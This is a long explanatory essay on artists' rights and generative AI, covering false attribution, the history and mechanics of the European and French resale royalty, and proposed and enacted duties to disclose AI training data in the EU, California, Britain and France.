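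By that standard, a seller could not print Gi's name in a headline and leave the denial in the image's metadata. Geddes's proposal to put the whole note in metadata avoids this problem as long as the sentence stays intact. If a website copied only the artist's name into a visible caption, the disclaimer would become a false credit. The name and the denial should therefore be in a single field that software cannot easily split.

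The note works less well for a general image generator, where "trained on work by Greg Rutkowski" could be true and still falsely imply that his work mattered to this picture.

Some artists would not want their names listed, however well the disclaimer was worded. Geddes mentions that the White House posted a Studio Ghibli-style picture of immigration officers arresting a crying woman. An illustrator might reasonably not want to be connected with such an image, even if the connection were accurate. Artists would therefore need to be able to decline source credit, so developers would have to record refusals as well as names.

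### Moral rights or trademark law

A 1988 US law required a similar disclaimer for films. Anyone distributing a materially altered version of a film on the National Film Registry, such as a colourised one, had to label it and state that the original director, screenwriter and other creators had not taken part in the changes. Congress repealed the requirement four years later, although the head of the Copyright Office had recommended expanding moral rights in films.

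Bambauer and Woods use this episode to argue that American law is too hostile to moral rights for new ones to succeed against AI. American negotiators kept the Berne Convention's moral-rights article out of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In 2005 Congress let households use software that skips objectionable scenes in films, over the directors' protests. American law also treats an employer as the author of what its employees create. A consultant on the film *Malcolm X* wrote some of its dialogue, but a federal appeals court refused to recognise him as a co-author, partly because it wanted one person in charge.

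They therefore expect that bills giving artists rights of attribution and integrity over AI-generated works will fail. They advise reformers to talk about money and incentives instead of an author's personality, and to rely on trademark law or ask Congress to amend it slightly.

Their history is persuasive about the right to be named and the right to object to changes, but less so about false credit, which American law already restricts through VARA, trademark law and the states' rights of publicity. The 1988 film label is their best evidence about false credit, but its repeal removed a duty to add a disclaimer and did not allow anyone to lie about who made a film. American lawmakers seem much more willing to protect a name when its misuse deceives buyers, which supports the advice about trademark law.

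Since the *Dastar* decision, some courts have rejected false advertising claims that were really about authorship, so artists are safer arguing that the seller traded on their name or implied their approval. Trademark law also doesn't protect buyers when the artist agrees to the deception. For example, Gi could have licensed his name for 5you's pictures without telling his fans.

The NO FAKES Act, the best-known federal bill in this area, would not have helped Hanuka much. It would protect people against realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, whether or not anyone profits from them, but "Punks by Hanuka" used the illustrator's name and manner of drawing, not his face or voice. Senators published a draft of the bill in October 2023, after a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd drew more than 11 million views, and reintroduced the bill in April 2025.

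Trademark law favours artists whose names buyers recognise. That would be a serious defect in a right to be named, since unknown illustrators need credit most, but it matters less for a right to refuse false credit, because sellers have little reason to use a name nobody knows. The harder case is malice, where someone posts a vile generated picture under an obscure illustrator's name to embarrass them and sells nothing. In Britain, section 84 could apply if the posting counts as exhibiting the picture or issuing copies. In the United States, the illustrator would probably have to rely on defamation or privacy law.

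## The resale royalty: where it came from and how it works

An artist who proves a false credit may win damages, but neither the right against false credit nor the right to be named brings in regular income. The resale right provides a small regular income by giving artists a share of the price when their work is resold. France passed the first resale royalty law in 1920, and its sponsors had to solve most of the problems that designers of artists' royalties still face.

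### Millet's *Angelus*

The usual account of the law begins with Jean-François Millet, who sold his painting *The Angelus* for about 1,000 francs. Millet died in 1875, and in 1889 the painting sold at auction for 553,000 francs. According to Fordham IPLJ's *NFT Creator Resale Royalties*, a short history by a law student, Millet's family grew poorer while a rich collector took the money, and the French public petitioned for a law to protect artists.

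The painting's value rose enormously, though the figures vary. WIPO gives about $100 for the first sale and $150,000 for the later one. At the exchange rate of the time, 553,000 francs was roughly $107,000, so the two accounts may describe different sales. The family's destitution is less certain. Art in Society's *End notes for Millet and the Angelus* suggests that people at the time may have exaggerated it for dramatic effect.

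The story also leaves out 31 years. A source quoted on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, credits Albert Vaunois with the idea of the right, which he proposed in the *Chronique de Paris* in 1893. By 1905 the Angelus was already a stock example. Le Droit d'Auteur (1905), the journal of the Berne Convention's office, called it "well-known" and turned to a more recent case, that of the landscape painter Lépine.

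Millet's was the campaign's most famous case, but the final push came after the First World War. Modern art fetched very high prices at Paris auctions in the first half of 1919, and Le Droit d'Auteur (1920) contrasted the profits with the precarious lives of artists, their widows and their children. Art in Society says that campaigners also wanted to help the widows of artists killed in the war. They could also cite a private syndicate of art investors that had apparently done well while paying artists a share of its proceeds.

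### The French law of 1920

The deputy André Hesse first proposed a levy on public art sales to benefit artists. Léon Bérard, who reported on the bill for a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, turned the levy into a right that belonged to the artist. The Chamber passed Bérard's version without debate in September 1919, and it became law on 20 May 1920.

Campaigners had complained about other people's profits, but Bérard gave artists a share of the whole resale price rather than a share of the profit. He argued that artists keep a creator's right in a work after selling it, whatever happens to its value. A painter would collect even if the painting had lost money, just as the taxman and the auctioneer did. A Belgian parliamentary report, described in Le Droit d'Auteur (1921), gave a more practical reason. Belgium's legislators had concluded that a share of the gain would require overly complex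 formalities and that the penalties would not work. An auctioneer knows the sale price but has to take the seller's word for what the painting cost.

The name *droit de suite*, literally "right of following," came from mortgage law, where a creditor's claim on land survives a change of owner. An artist's claim on a painting survives its sale in much the same way.

Bérard also made the right inalienable, so artists could not sell it or give it away during their lifetimes. The poverty that made artists sell paintings for very low prices would have made them sell the right too. Bérard thought it would be strange for a business agent, or perhaps a moneylender, to claim the creator's share at an auction. Artists who had already signed away their copyright still received the new right.

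The law covered only public auctions. The committee thought that artists could not practically enforce claims on private sales, and Bérard told a newspaper that intervening in them meant intervening in private life.

Later accounts often get the rates wrong. *The Role of Black Artists* (Stanfield, 2024) describes a flat 3 per cent, but the law's full text in *Le Droit d'Auteur* (1920) has a scale rising from 1 per cent for prices from 1,000 francs to 3 per cent above 50,000. On that scale, Millet's family would have received about 16,000 francs from the 1889 auction of the *Angelus*, 16 times what he had been paid for it.

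Some artists called the rates ridiculously low. Others objected that the scale gave most to painters who were already doing well and nothing to those whose work sold for less than 1,000 francs. The committee had kept the rates modest to protect the Paris art market, but it had no answer yet to the complaint about the scale.

Auctioneers also had to know before a sale which works were subject to the royalty and whom to pay, so Bérard's report called for an artists' society and an up-to-date list of works and rights holders. The journal's writers imagined artists registering each work with a photograph, or with a fingerprint that matched one on the work itself, which would also have protected buyers against fakes. The government settled for lists of artists, which are much easier to maintain than lists of all their works. From February 1921, artists' agents could use the *Journal officiel*,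 the state gazette, to publish alphabetical lists of the artists they represented.

### From one country to a hundred

After France, Belgium adopted the right in 1921 and Czechoslovakia in 1926. The Belgian debate raised an issue that still limits the right, which is whether artists can claim it abroad when their own countries have no such law. The Berne Convention generally requires member countries to treat foreign authors like their own, but the Belgian deputy Wauwermans thought a Belgian auction would not owe a royalty to, say, a Dutch painter, whose country had no such law. *Le Droit d'Auteur* called this reasoning specious.

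Wauwermans's side won in 1948, when a revision of the Convention added Article 14ter. It describes an inalienable right to an interest in any sale of an original work of art, or of a writer's or composer's original manuscript, after the author first transfers it. Countries can choose whether to adopt the right, and they set the rates and collection procedure. Artists can claim it abroad only if their own country's law provides for it. Because the United States has not adopted the right, a French painter gets nothing when a canvas sells in New York, and an American painter gets nothing when one sells in Paris.

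Most EU countries had the right by the 1990s, but with different rates and rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/84/EC* (2001) harmonised them, mainly because the differences encouraged sellers to move sales to countries that charged less or nothing. Member states had until 1 January 2006 to comply, and some were introducing the right for the first time (Trautmann, 2012, *Artist's Resale Right (Droit de Suite)*).

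The United Kingdom introduced the resale right through *The Artist's Resale Right Regulations 2006* (2006), whose explanatory note calls it a new intellectual property right. Until 2012, only living artists could claim it, because the EU directive let countries new to the right delay payments to heirs. The UK has kept the right since leaving the EU.

Lazerow's *Art Resale Royalty Options* (2015) counted 78 countries with resale royalty laws at the end of 2013, and listed New Zealand and South Korea among those without one. New Zealand has since passed the Resale Right for Visual Artists Act 2023, under which artists have earned 5 per cent on eligible sales since December 2024. South Korea passed a law in 2023 that introduces the right from July 2027. *A vital income for visual artists*, a publication by CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies, puts the total at more than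 100 countries, but reports that only a limited number have effective systems for paying the royalty. It names Algeria, Brazil, India and Ivory Coast as countries whose laws need proper implementation. China and Japan still have no such right.

### California and Congress

The United States is the largest art market without a resale right. In 1971 the curator Seth Siegelaub and the lawyer Robert Projansky tried to create one by contract. Their model sale agreement gave artists 15 per cent of any profit on resale, but it never became standard practice.

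California passed a resale royalty law in 1976 after a dispute that resembles the Millet story. A collector had bought Robert Rauschenberg's *Thaw* for $900 and sold it in 1973 for $85,000. According to Fordham IPLJ, Rauschenberg punched the seller in the stomach and then lobbied for legislation. The act gave artists 5 per cent of the resale price if the work sold for more than $1,000 and for more than the seller had paid. The seller had to live in California or the sale had to take place there, and the artist had to be a US citizen or to have lived in the state for two years.

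Stanfield reports that no more than about 400 artists had received a total of $328,000 in resale royalties by 2018, an average of around $820 each over four decades. Artists had a right to the money, but no organization comparable to the European collecting societies systematically claimed it for them.

In 2011 a group of artists and heirs sued Sotheby's, Christie's and eBay for unpaid royalties. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that California could not regulate sales outside the state. In 2018, in *Close v. Sotheby's*, the same court held that federal copyright law barred almost all of the remaining claims. Under the federal first sale doctrine, someone who lawfully owns a copy of a work may sell it without the author's permission, and the court reasoned that a state could not require a royalty on such sales. Only claims over resales in 1977 survived, because the federal statute took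 effect at the start of 1978.

Congress could still create a national right, though bills from 2011 and 2014 did not pass. The first would have charged 7 per cent on auction sales of $10,000 or more and split the money between artists and a fund for museums. The second would have charged 5 per cent above $5,000, up to a maximum of $35,000 per sale. The US Copyright Office opposed the idea in 1992 but withdrew its opposition in 2013, after two decades of studies suggested that a royalty was unlikely to drive sales abroad or much reduce the prices artists get when they first sell their work.

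### What a European sale pays

The directive requires a royalty when an art market professional takes part in a resale as seller, buyer or intermediary. It therefore covers gallery sales as well as the auctions covered by the French law of 1920. No royalty is due on sales made directly between private individuals, or when a private owner sells to a non-profit museum that is open to the public. Member states may also exempt a gallery that bought a work directly from the artist less than three years earlier and resells it for no more than €10,000. This helps dealers take risks on new artists.

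The seller pays the royalty, unless a country makes the dealer or auction house liable instead of the seller or jointly with them. Each country sets the minimum sale price at which the royalty applies, up to €3,000. Stanfield gives the minimum as €400 in Germany, €3,000 in Austria and £1,000 in Britain. A low minimum helps new artists, but 4 per cent of €400 is only €16, and collecting it costs money.

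The rates fall as the price rises, the reverse of the French scale of 1920. Each rate applies only to its own slice of the price, excluding tax. A painting that sells for €600,000 would therefore pay:

| Slice of the price | Rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| First €50,000 | 4% | €2,000 |
| €50,000 to €200,000 | 3% | €4,500 |
| €200,000 to €350,000 | 1% | €1,500 |
| €350,000 to €500,000 | 0.5% | €750 |
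| €500,000 to €600,000 | 0.25% | €250 |
| Total | 1.5% overall | €9,000 |

The royalty on a single sale cannot exceed €12,500. The first €500,000 of the price yields €8,750, and the next €1.5 million, at 0.25 per cent, yields the remaining €3,750, so the royalty reaches its maximum at a price of €2 million. The royalty on a painting that sells for €20 million is also €12,500, or about 0.06 per cent of the price. Countries may charge 5 per cent instead of 4 on the first slice of the price, which adds up to €500 to the royalty and means it reaches the maximum at €1.8 million.

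The falling scale and the cap are meant to keep sales from moving to New York, though they look unfair to very successful artists. Owners of expensive paintings have the most to gain from moving a sale, and the directive's preamble mentions the risk of relocation. A seller is unlikely to ship a €20 million painting across the Atlantic to save €12,500.

The right lasts as long as copyright, usually until 70 years after the artist's death, and artists cannot waive it, even in advance. Otherwise, a dealer with more bargaining power than a young painter could make a waiver a standard term of the first sale.

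Few artists could monitor every auction house and gallery, so most countries with a working system rely on collecting societies, such as ADAGP in France and DACS in Britain. Dealers and auction houses report their sales, and the society checks them against its lists of artists and heirs, claims the royalties and passes on the money. The directive gives artists the right to demand the sales information they need. National inheritance law determines who the heirs are. In France, a file compiled for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2012-276 QPC du 28 septembre 2012* (2012) traces the current rule on heirs back to the 1920 law. Finding heirs is easiest when the family has already joined a society, and hardest when the artist was obscure or the estate has passed through several generations.

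According to ADAGP's data, managing the right costs about 0.027 per cent of the turnover of galleries and auction houses. ADAGP benefits from the right, but even several times that amount would be small. Getting honest returns from dealers is a bigger problem. Mark Stephens, then chairman of DACS, told a WIPO conference in 2017 that many dealers sent in no returns or dishonest ones, and that the society had no power to audit their books.

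### Has it harmed the art market?

CISAC calculates that in 2024 the royalty amounted to 1.75 per cent of the value of post-war and contemporary auction sales in the UK, and 1.48 per cent in France. These averages include sales of works by Americans and others who cannot claim the royalty. The buyer of *Edmond de Belamy* paid a premium of $82,500 on top of a winning bid of $350,000. On a European resale with a winning bid of €350,000, the artist's royalty would be €8,000, about a tenth of that premium.

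Opponents predict that the royalty will lower prices and drive sellers elsewhere. WIPO reported in 2017 that various empirical studies, including one then under way by the economists Kathryn Graddy and Joëlle Farchy, showed no demonstrable damage to prices or to the competitiveness of art markets. These findings and the US Copyright Office's change of mind are fairly good evidence that a small, capped royalty does little harm.

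Supporters' other evidence is much weaker. Stephens said that the number of commercial galleries in Britain had grown fivefold since 2006 and that prices had soared, but art prices rose in many countries over those years, including some without a royalty. The United States, which has no national royalty, accounted for nearly half of the world's art sales in 2021, but New York was a centre of the art trade long before Britain had a resale right, so the American share doesn't show that the royalty drives business away.

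The studies are also weak evidence about the effects of a large royalty. European rates are low partly because legislators feared that sales would move elsewhere, and that precaution may be why there has been no visible harm.

Who receives the money is less clear. Stanfield reports that by 2020 the British scheme had paid over £65 million to more than 5,000 artists. That is roughly £13,000 each over 14 years, but the average doesn't show what a typical artist received, since a few whose work resells often will receive far more than the rest. Neither this total nor CISAC's percentages separate living artists from estates. Estates probably receive a large part, because a painter who starts selling at 30 and dies at 80 can collect for 50 years, and the heirs for another 70, often when prices are highest.

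Some estates spend their royalties on the artist's legacy. Marc Chagall's granddaughter told WIPO that royalties were crucial to a committee that catalogues and authenticates his work. The director of a museum devoted to the English painter Alfred Munnings, who died in 1959, credits them with paying for professional management. Whether this counts as a success depends on the purpose of the right. Such spending fits the French campaigners' concern for widows and children fairly well, but it does little to support working artists.

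### The economists' objection

Markets can look healthy even if artists are paying for the royalty themselves through lower initial prices. Suppose a young painter's canvas would sell for €1,000 without a royalty. The buyer thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will resell through a gallery for €20,000 in 20 years, when a 4 per cent royalty would be €800. The expected royalty is €80, or about €30 today when discounted at 5 per cent a year, so a careful buyer would offer about €970.

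The painter has given up €30 now for an expected €80 in 20 years. A painter who is short of money might discount the future at 10 per cent a year, which makes the €80 worth only about €12 today. That painter is €18 worse off and cannot undo the exchange, because the right is inalienable. Most artists' work never resells for much, so most would accept a lower price now and never see a royalty. In effect, poor artists would subsidise successful ones. Lazerow lists many works opposing the right, including Stephen Weil's article "Resale Royalties: Nobody Benefits".

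Supporters can reply that few people who spend €1,000 on a young painter's work make this calculation, and many buy because they like the picture. If buyers ignore the royalty, the painter loses nothing. If they account for it, the loss in this example is small, and the painter gains something like insurance against missing out on a great success. Bérard's argument also applies, since the people most eager to sell the right are those who needed money too badly to get a good price for their work. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on how buyers behave, which is difficult to observe. A 3 per cent discount on an unknown painter's first sales would be almost impossible to detect in auction data.

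The fairness of the right is also disputed, and Lazerow distinguishes two justifications for it. One compares painters with novelists, who earn a royalty on every copy sold, while painters earn mostly by selling single objects. The other treats the owner and the artist as partners, because the artist's later work and reputation raise the value of earlier canvases. The partnership argument would support a share of the profit, but it gives no good reason to charge an owner who resells at a loss. The comparison with novelists fits the European rules better, since novelists earn royalties even if the bookseller loses money.

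### Four conditions

The resale right works, where it does, because of four features of the art trade.

The resale royalty applies to a physical object, which the directive's preamble describes as the medium that contains the protected work. Belgium's legislators made a similar point in 1921, when they said that a work of art has its value as a unique copy. Prints, photographs and casts also qualify if the artist made or authorised them in limited numbers, though Lazerow criticises the European rules because they don't specify how many copies count as limited. An image file that anyone can duplicate has no particular copy to follow from owner to owner. Blockchain tokens were supposed to supply one, but most trading in them has moved to marketplaces that do not require a royalty.

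Each object has an identified artist. The signature, the catalogue and the trade's interest in authenticity usually establish who the artist is before a sale, because the name is much of what the buyer is paying for. Two or three joint authors cause little difficulty.

A resale royalty is a percentage of the sale price, so that price must be public or someone must disclose it. Auction prices are public, which is one reason the French began with auctions. Extending the right to gallery sales made it depend on honest reporting.

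Finally, a professional intermediary handles the sale. A dealer or auction house has an address, keeps accounts and can withhold the royalty before paying the seller. Private sales have no such intermediary, which is why the right has never applied to them in Europe.

A resale of *Edmond de Belamy* through a Paris auction house would easily meet three of the conditions, because the portrait is a single print on canvas, the price would be public and a professional would handle the sale. The 2018 auction at Christie's would not have qualified for the royalty even in Europe, because Obvious was selling the work for the first time. The offer of *La Baronne de Belamy* at Sotheby's was a resale.

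The royalty belongs to the author of an original work, and it applies only if the artist made the work and copyright protects it. If Edmond is a synthetic output, as seems likely, it has no such artist and no royalty is due on its resale. In practice, a French auction house that had catalogued the portrait under the name Obvious might pay without asking whether the collective's choices amounted to authorship, because only the seller would have much reason to raise the question.

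If a court did accept the three members of Obvious as authors, they would receive only €8,412.50 from a resale at €432,500, or about €2,800 each. (The 2018 price was $432,500.) They would receive no royalty from a resale in New York.

Under either answer, the painters whose 15,000 portraits trained the generator would receive nothing. Their own canvases would earn a royalty if a dealer resold them within 70 years of the painter's death, but selling Edmond does not resell any of those canvases. CISAC presents the resale right as a way to help artists cope with generative AI, and it does provide some income to artists whose work resells. But an AI company that copies a painting to train a model has not resold it, so it owes no resale royalty.

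## The duty to give information: from sales records to training records

The resale directive also gives artists a right to information, which would be easier to extend to AI than the royalty itself. Artists cannot claim a royalty on a sale they don't know about, so Article 9 lets them require dealers and auction houses to provide the information they need to collect it. Artists whose work may have been used to train AI have a similar problem, because an illustrator who wants to object to training, negotiate a licence or sue must first find out whether the developer used their pictures.

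### Questioning a dealer

For three years after a resale, Article 9 of the directive lets the artist or the heirs require any art market professional who took part in it to supply any information they need to secure payment. The directive leaves the procedure to each country.

Under Britain's 2006 regulations, a painter whose canvas has been resold by a London gallery can ask the gallery for the information needed to calculate the royalty, and for the name and address of whoever owes it if the gallery doesn't owe it. The collecting society DACS usually asks on the painter's behalf. The gallery must do everything in its power to answer within 90 days, and if it doesn't answer, the painter can seek a court order. The information the gallery discloses remains confidential.

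A painter can easily tell whether the answer to a request is complete, because they need only a price, a date and the name of the person who owes the money. But a British request must concern a particular sale, so it doesn't help a painter who never heard about the sale. DACS tries to get round this by asking dealers for regular reports of their sales.

German law lets a collecting society ask a dealer which of an artist's works the dealer helped to resell in the past three years, so the society doesn't need to know about a particular sale before asking. The dealer can keep the seller's name private by paying the royalty. If the society has good reason to doubt the answer, it can demand an inspection of the dealer's books. The dealer chooses whether the society or an accountant does the inspection, and pays for it if the answer turns out to be wrong. In Britain, DACS cannot demand an inspection.

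### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, passed in June 2024, requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model to publish, without being asked, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright owners exercise and enforce their rights.

The right to opt out needs enforcing most. Developers who train in Europe rely on an exception in the 2019 copyright directive for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The exception applies only if the developer had lawful access to the works and the owners had not reserved their rights. Lawyers dispute whether it covers training generative AI at all, and a Hungarian court has put a related question about a chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice, which could rule in early 2027. Maurel (2026) argues in *Rapport fait au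 nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report to the French National Assembly, that the opt-out hardly works in practice, and the legal scholar Alexandra Bensamoun called it a "sweet dream". There is no standard way to opt out, and owners can't check whether a developer has respected their choice.

The summary could in theory solve the second problem. The European Commission published the official template in July 2025. Developers name the main datasets they used and list only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

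Suppose a large developer collected two billion pictures from ten million websites, an average of 200 per site. Its list would contain a million domains. An illustrator whose own site supplied 1,000 pictures would probably be on it, while one whose site supplied 40 might not be. If a small company had collected the same pictures, it would have to list only 1,000 domains, and neither illustrator would be likely to appear.

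Even the first illustrator might be hard to find. The template asks only for the main part of each web address, so a portfolio hosted on a bigger service would be listed only under the service's name, as would pictures the developer had collected from a social network. Illustrators learn something useful only if they find their own site on the list. The names of the datasets can be more helpful, because an artist can search a public dataset.

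The Commission can fine a developer that publishes no summary, but the Act gives the illustrator no right to ask about a particular picture.

The Act's origin labels are even less useful for this purpose because they don't name source artists. Companies that offer image generators must mark outputs as artificial in a form that software can detect. This duty began in August 2026, but an amendment that summer gave companies a few more months to comply for generators already on the market.

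In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament went much further and called for full transparency about the protected works used in training. It added that if a company fails to provide this, the law should, under certain conditions, presume that the company used the work in question unless the company proves otherwise. Maurel agrees with the Parliament about transparency but expects that changing the EU rules would take three to five years.

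### California and Britain

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a general description of their datasets online, including who supplied or owns them, roughly how many items they contain, whether any items are under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets. A developer could comply by stating that it used about two billion captioned pictures from the public web, many of them copyrighted, but this wouldn't help an individual artist learn whether their work was used.

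AB 412, a bill that California's Assembly passed in 2025, is much closer to Article 9. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used, and let the owner of a work ask whether it was among them. An owner who got no proper answer could sue. The bill covers only works on record with the US Copyright Office, which leaves out most illustrators' pictures, because few illustrators register everything they draw. But registration gives the developer a definite title and owner to look for.

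In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to add a transparency duty for AI developers to a data bill, but the House of Commons removed it each time. The final Act only required the government to report on the subject. The government's report on copyright and AI, published in March 2026, kept disclosure of training material under review and didn't propose an immediate duty. British painters can get a court to make a gallery reveal a sale price, but they have no comparable right to information from an AI company that may have copied work they put online.

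### The French presumption

French artists who sue an AI company have to prove that it used their work, but the company holds most of the evidence. Rights holders and AI companies held talks about this in 2025 without reaching an agreement, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. Senators from several parties then proposed changing the burden of proof.

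The French Senate unanimously passed the *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) on 8 April 2026. Under the bill's single article, a court hearing a civil case would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if a piece of evidence made this plausible. The evidence could concern how the provider developed or deployed the system, or what the system generated. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

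Suppose an illustrator sues the company behind an image generator. The illustrator first produces some evidence. Maurel's examples include proof that the company used a pirate library, a model that can reproduce a protected work from memory, and outputs "in the style of" the claimant, like the Studio Ghibli pictures of March 2025. If the judge finds it plausible that the company used the illustrator's drawings, the court treats the use as a fact unless the company shows that it didn't use them.

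The illustrator still hasn't won. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, stressed in its opinion of March 2026 that the bill presumes use, not infringement. The company could still argue that the exception for text and data mining covered the use, and an illustrator who had never opted out might well lose. The bill would remove one of the two main obstacles.

The Conseil d'État found no conflict with the constitution or with EU law, because EU countries can set their own rules of evidence. French copyright law already uses a similar presumption to settle who the author of a work is.

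Scheduling has delayed the bill more than legal objections have. The Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes on 2 June, but the deputies ran out of time to debate it in the chamber that month (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). On 18 November the committee voted for a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day the Socialist group, which controlled the agenda, put the bill before the full Assembly. President Macron's party had already tried to slow it down, and the far-right National Rally now did the same with a series of further amendments (Burnod, *PPL Darcos*, 2026). The day ended without a vote (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

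The compromise may have made the bill easier to pass in the Assembly but harder to enact, because any change to the Senate's text sends the bill back to the Senate. Maurel had warned in June that only an unchanged text was likely to become law before parliament stops work for the 2027 presidential election.

### Amendment AC5

The amendment most like Article 9 never got into the text. *Amendement N°AC5* (Ludmann, 2026) covered outputs so close in style to an identifiable author's work that the public might confuse the two. It would have let the author ask the company for information establishing the nature and extent of its use of their works in training. If the company refused or didn't reply within sixty days, the law would have presumed that it had used the works.

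Ludmann accepted that copyright doesn't protect style and said that the amendment would not change this. Resemblance would only have entitled an artist to ask whether a developer had used their pictures. That is a sensible use of style, because a close resemblance gives an artist reason to suspect this even though it isn't an infringement. Under the amendment, Greg Rutkowski could have sent a letter instead of hiring a lawyer, whereas the Senate's bill would help him only after a lawsuit had begun.

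The amendment had weaknesses too. An illustrator with an ordinary style could rarely have shown a risk of confusion, even if the developer had copied all of their work. It gave the right to "this author" without mentioning heirs, so it is unclear whether Kim Jung Gi's family could have used it. The presumption applied only if the company refused or did not reply, so a company that sent a link to its EU summary on the fifty-ninth day could have argued that it had answered. AC5 also had no equivalent of Germany's rule on inspecting dealers' books, which exists because people who owe money sometimes give bad answers.

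Maurel's report on the committee's meeting of 2 June contains no vote on AC5, and the committee approved the article unchanged. This left the duties and proposals as follows:

| Rule | Who can ask | What the answer covers | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale right, British version | The artist, heirs or their representative | The royalty due and who owes it | A court order after 90 days |
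| EU training-data summary | Nobody; the developer publishes it | Main datasets and largest web domains | A possible fine from the Commission |
| California, AB 2013 | Nobody; the developer publishes it | A general description of the datasets | The law sets no penalty of its own |
| California, AB 412 (bill) | The owner of a work on record with the Copyright Office | Whether the developer used the work | The owner can sue |
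| French presumption (bill) | Anyone claiming rights in a civil case | Whether the provider used the work | The court treats the work as used |
| AC5 (not adopted in June) | An author whose style an output closely resembles | The nature and extent of the use | Presumed use after 60 days |

### Is resemblance good evidence?

Some deputies thought the French bill required too little evidence for its presumption to apply. *Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) would have required a body of serious evidence pointing the same way, rather than a single piece. The committee rejected it after Maurel objected that it would make creators prove what the presumption was supposed to establish. Another amendment, by Thevenot and Genetet, would have prevented courts from relying on similarity of style alone.

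Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supported the bill, told the committee that a model can pick up an author's style without ever having processed the author's works. This is correct, because thousands of people imitate popular illustrators online, and a generator trained only on the imitations would probably produce images in a similar style.

The Belamy portrait is an example of how such a case might go. If the bill had been French law in 2018, the painter Glenn Brown, whose work the portrait resembles, might have persuaded a judge that Obvious had plausibly trained on his canvases. Obvious would then have had to produce its list of 15,000 portraits. The resemblance could easily be a coincidence, since both Brown and Obvious draw on old masters, and if Brown's work wasn't on the list, that would probably have ended the case.

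So a low bar is a small burden for a developer that kept its list but a large one for a developer that didn't. This seems to be intentional. Béatrice Piron, another deputy who supported the bill, told the committee that providers would only need to keep a register of their training data. The French bill of 2023 had tried to create the same incentive to keep records by taxing AI works of unknown origin.

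### Proving a negative

The usual objection is that nobody can prove a picture was absent from billions of others. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that requiring this impossible proof would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies.

Software can make training pictures easier to search by reducing each one to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the file. A common type is 64 bits, or eight bytes, so fingerprints for two billion pictures would take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If an illustrator sent in 1,000 drawings, the company could compute their fingerprints, look for matches and have a person check the likely ones.

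This wouldn't catch everything, because simple fingerprints fail on heavily cropped images and a fan's careful copy of a drawing might not match the original. But a court in a civil case doesn't need certainty. A company that could show it had searched a complete register and found nothing would have a good defence.

The objection is much stronger for companies that don't have the data. 5you, the developer who imitated Kim Jung Gi, knew which drawings were used for the extra training but could not have checked the billions of pictures used to train the general model. The Senate's bill applies to providers of systems as well as providers of models, so it might cover such a developer. An amendment in committee would have limited it to providers of models. Maurel opposed this because companies that adapt a model can also enrich it and profit from it, and a narrower rule would make responsibility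 easy to evade. The fairest solution would be to let developers like 5you refer the question to whoever trained the original model, and to hold such developers responsible only for what they added.

It is also hard to know whether a register is complete. Bodart pointed out that a company could give the judge a partial or cleaned-up version of its data, and the judge wouldn't be able to tell. DACS has the same problem with dishonest dealers, but the buyer and seller often have their own records of the sale, while there may be no second record of the training data.

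### The cost of a catalogue

Developers also say they can't catalogue the rights in everything they collect. This is a fair complaint about proposals that would require them to list authors, but it doesn't apply to those that would require only a list of files, which is much easier to compile.

Software can record each file's address, fingerprint and date of collection as it downloads the file, but finding out who made a picture often requires a person. Checking two billion pictures at ten seconds each would take about 5.6 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,800 people. Many would take longer, since many pictures online carry no name or the wrong one.

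A right to ask avoids most of this cost, because the artists supply the names. The developer doesn't need to know who made a picture until someone sends in a copy and claims it. Article 9 works the same way, and the lower cost is the best reason to prefer AB 412 and AC5 to a published list of every artist. But artists must first suspect that their work was used, and most will never ask. A collecting society could make bulk requests for its members, as DACS does with dealers.

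The French deputies also discussed a safe harbour, proposed by Bothorel (2026) in *Amendement N° AC9*, that would have exempted providers from the presumption if they met their transparency duties under the AI Act. The committee was right to reject it, because a provider could have avoided the presumption by publishing its list of the largest 10 per cent of domains, and an illustrator whose small site was in the other 90 per cent would have had no way to learn more.

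Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC12*, made the better point that a heavy burden of proof might lead companies to stop relying on the exception for text and data mining, although EU law allows them to use it. Companies that respect opt-outs would need records to prove it, and some might decide that licences were safer. Supporters of the bill would welcome that result. Whether it is a good one depends on whether you think the exception should have covered generative AI.

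AI companies have also warned that some models could leave France. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA*, notes that they gave no example. Maurel replied that people said the same when France required streaming platforms to invest in French productions, and Netflix stayed. One company's decision to stay in a large market is only mild evidence about what others would do, but it is better evidence than a warning without an example.

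### Trade secrets

Developers treat the contents of their training sets as commercially valuable, and under the AI Act's preamble the Commission should take account of trade secrets in the template. This is one reason the summary is so general. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block California's AB 2013, arguing that even a general description would give away its secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

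The art trade is secretive too. Dealers guard their clients' names and their prices, and a collector who needs money may not want anyone to know. The resale rules allow for this while keeping the duty to give information. In Britain the artist must keep the information confidential, and in Germany the dealer can keep the seller's name private by paying the royalty.

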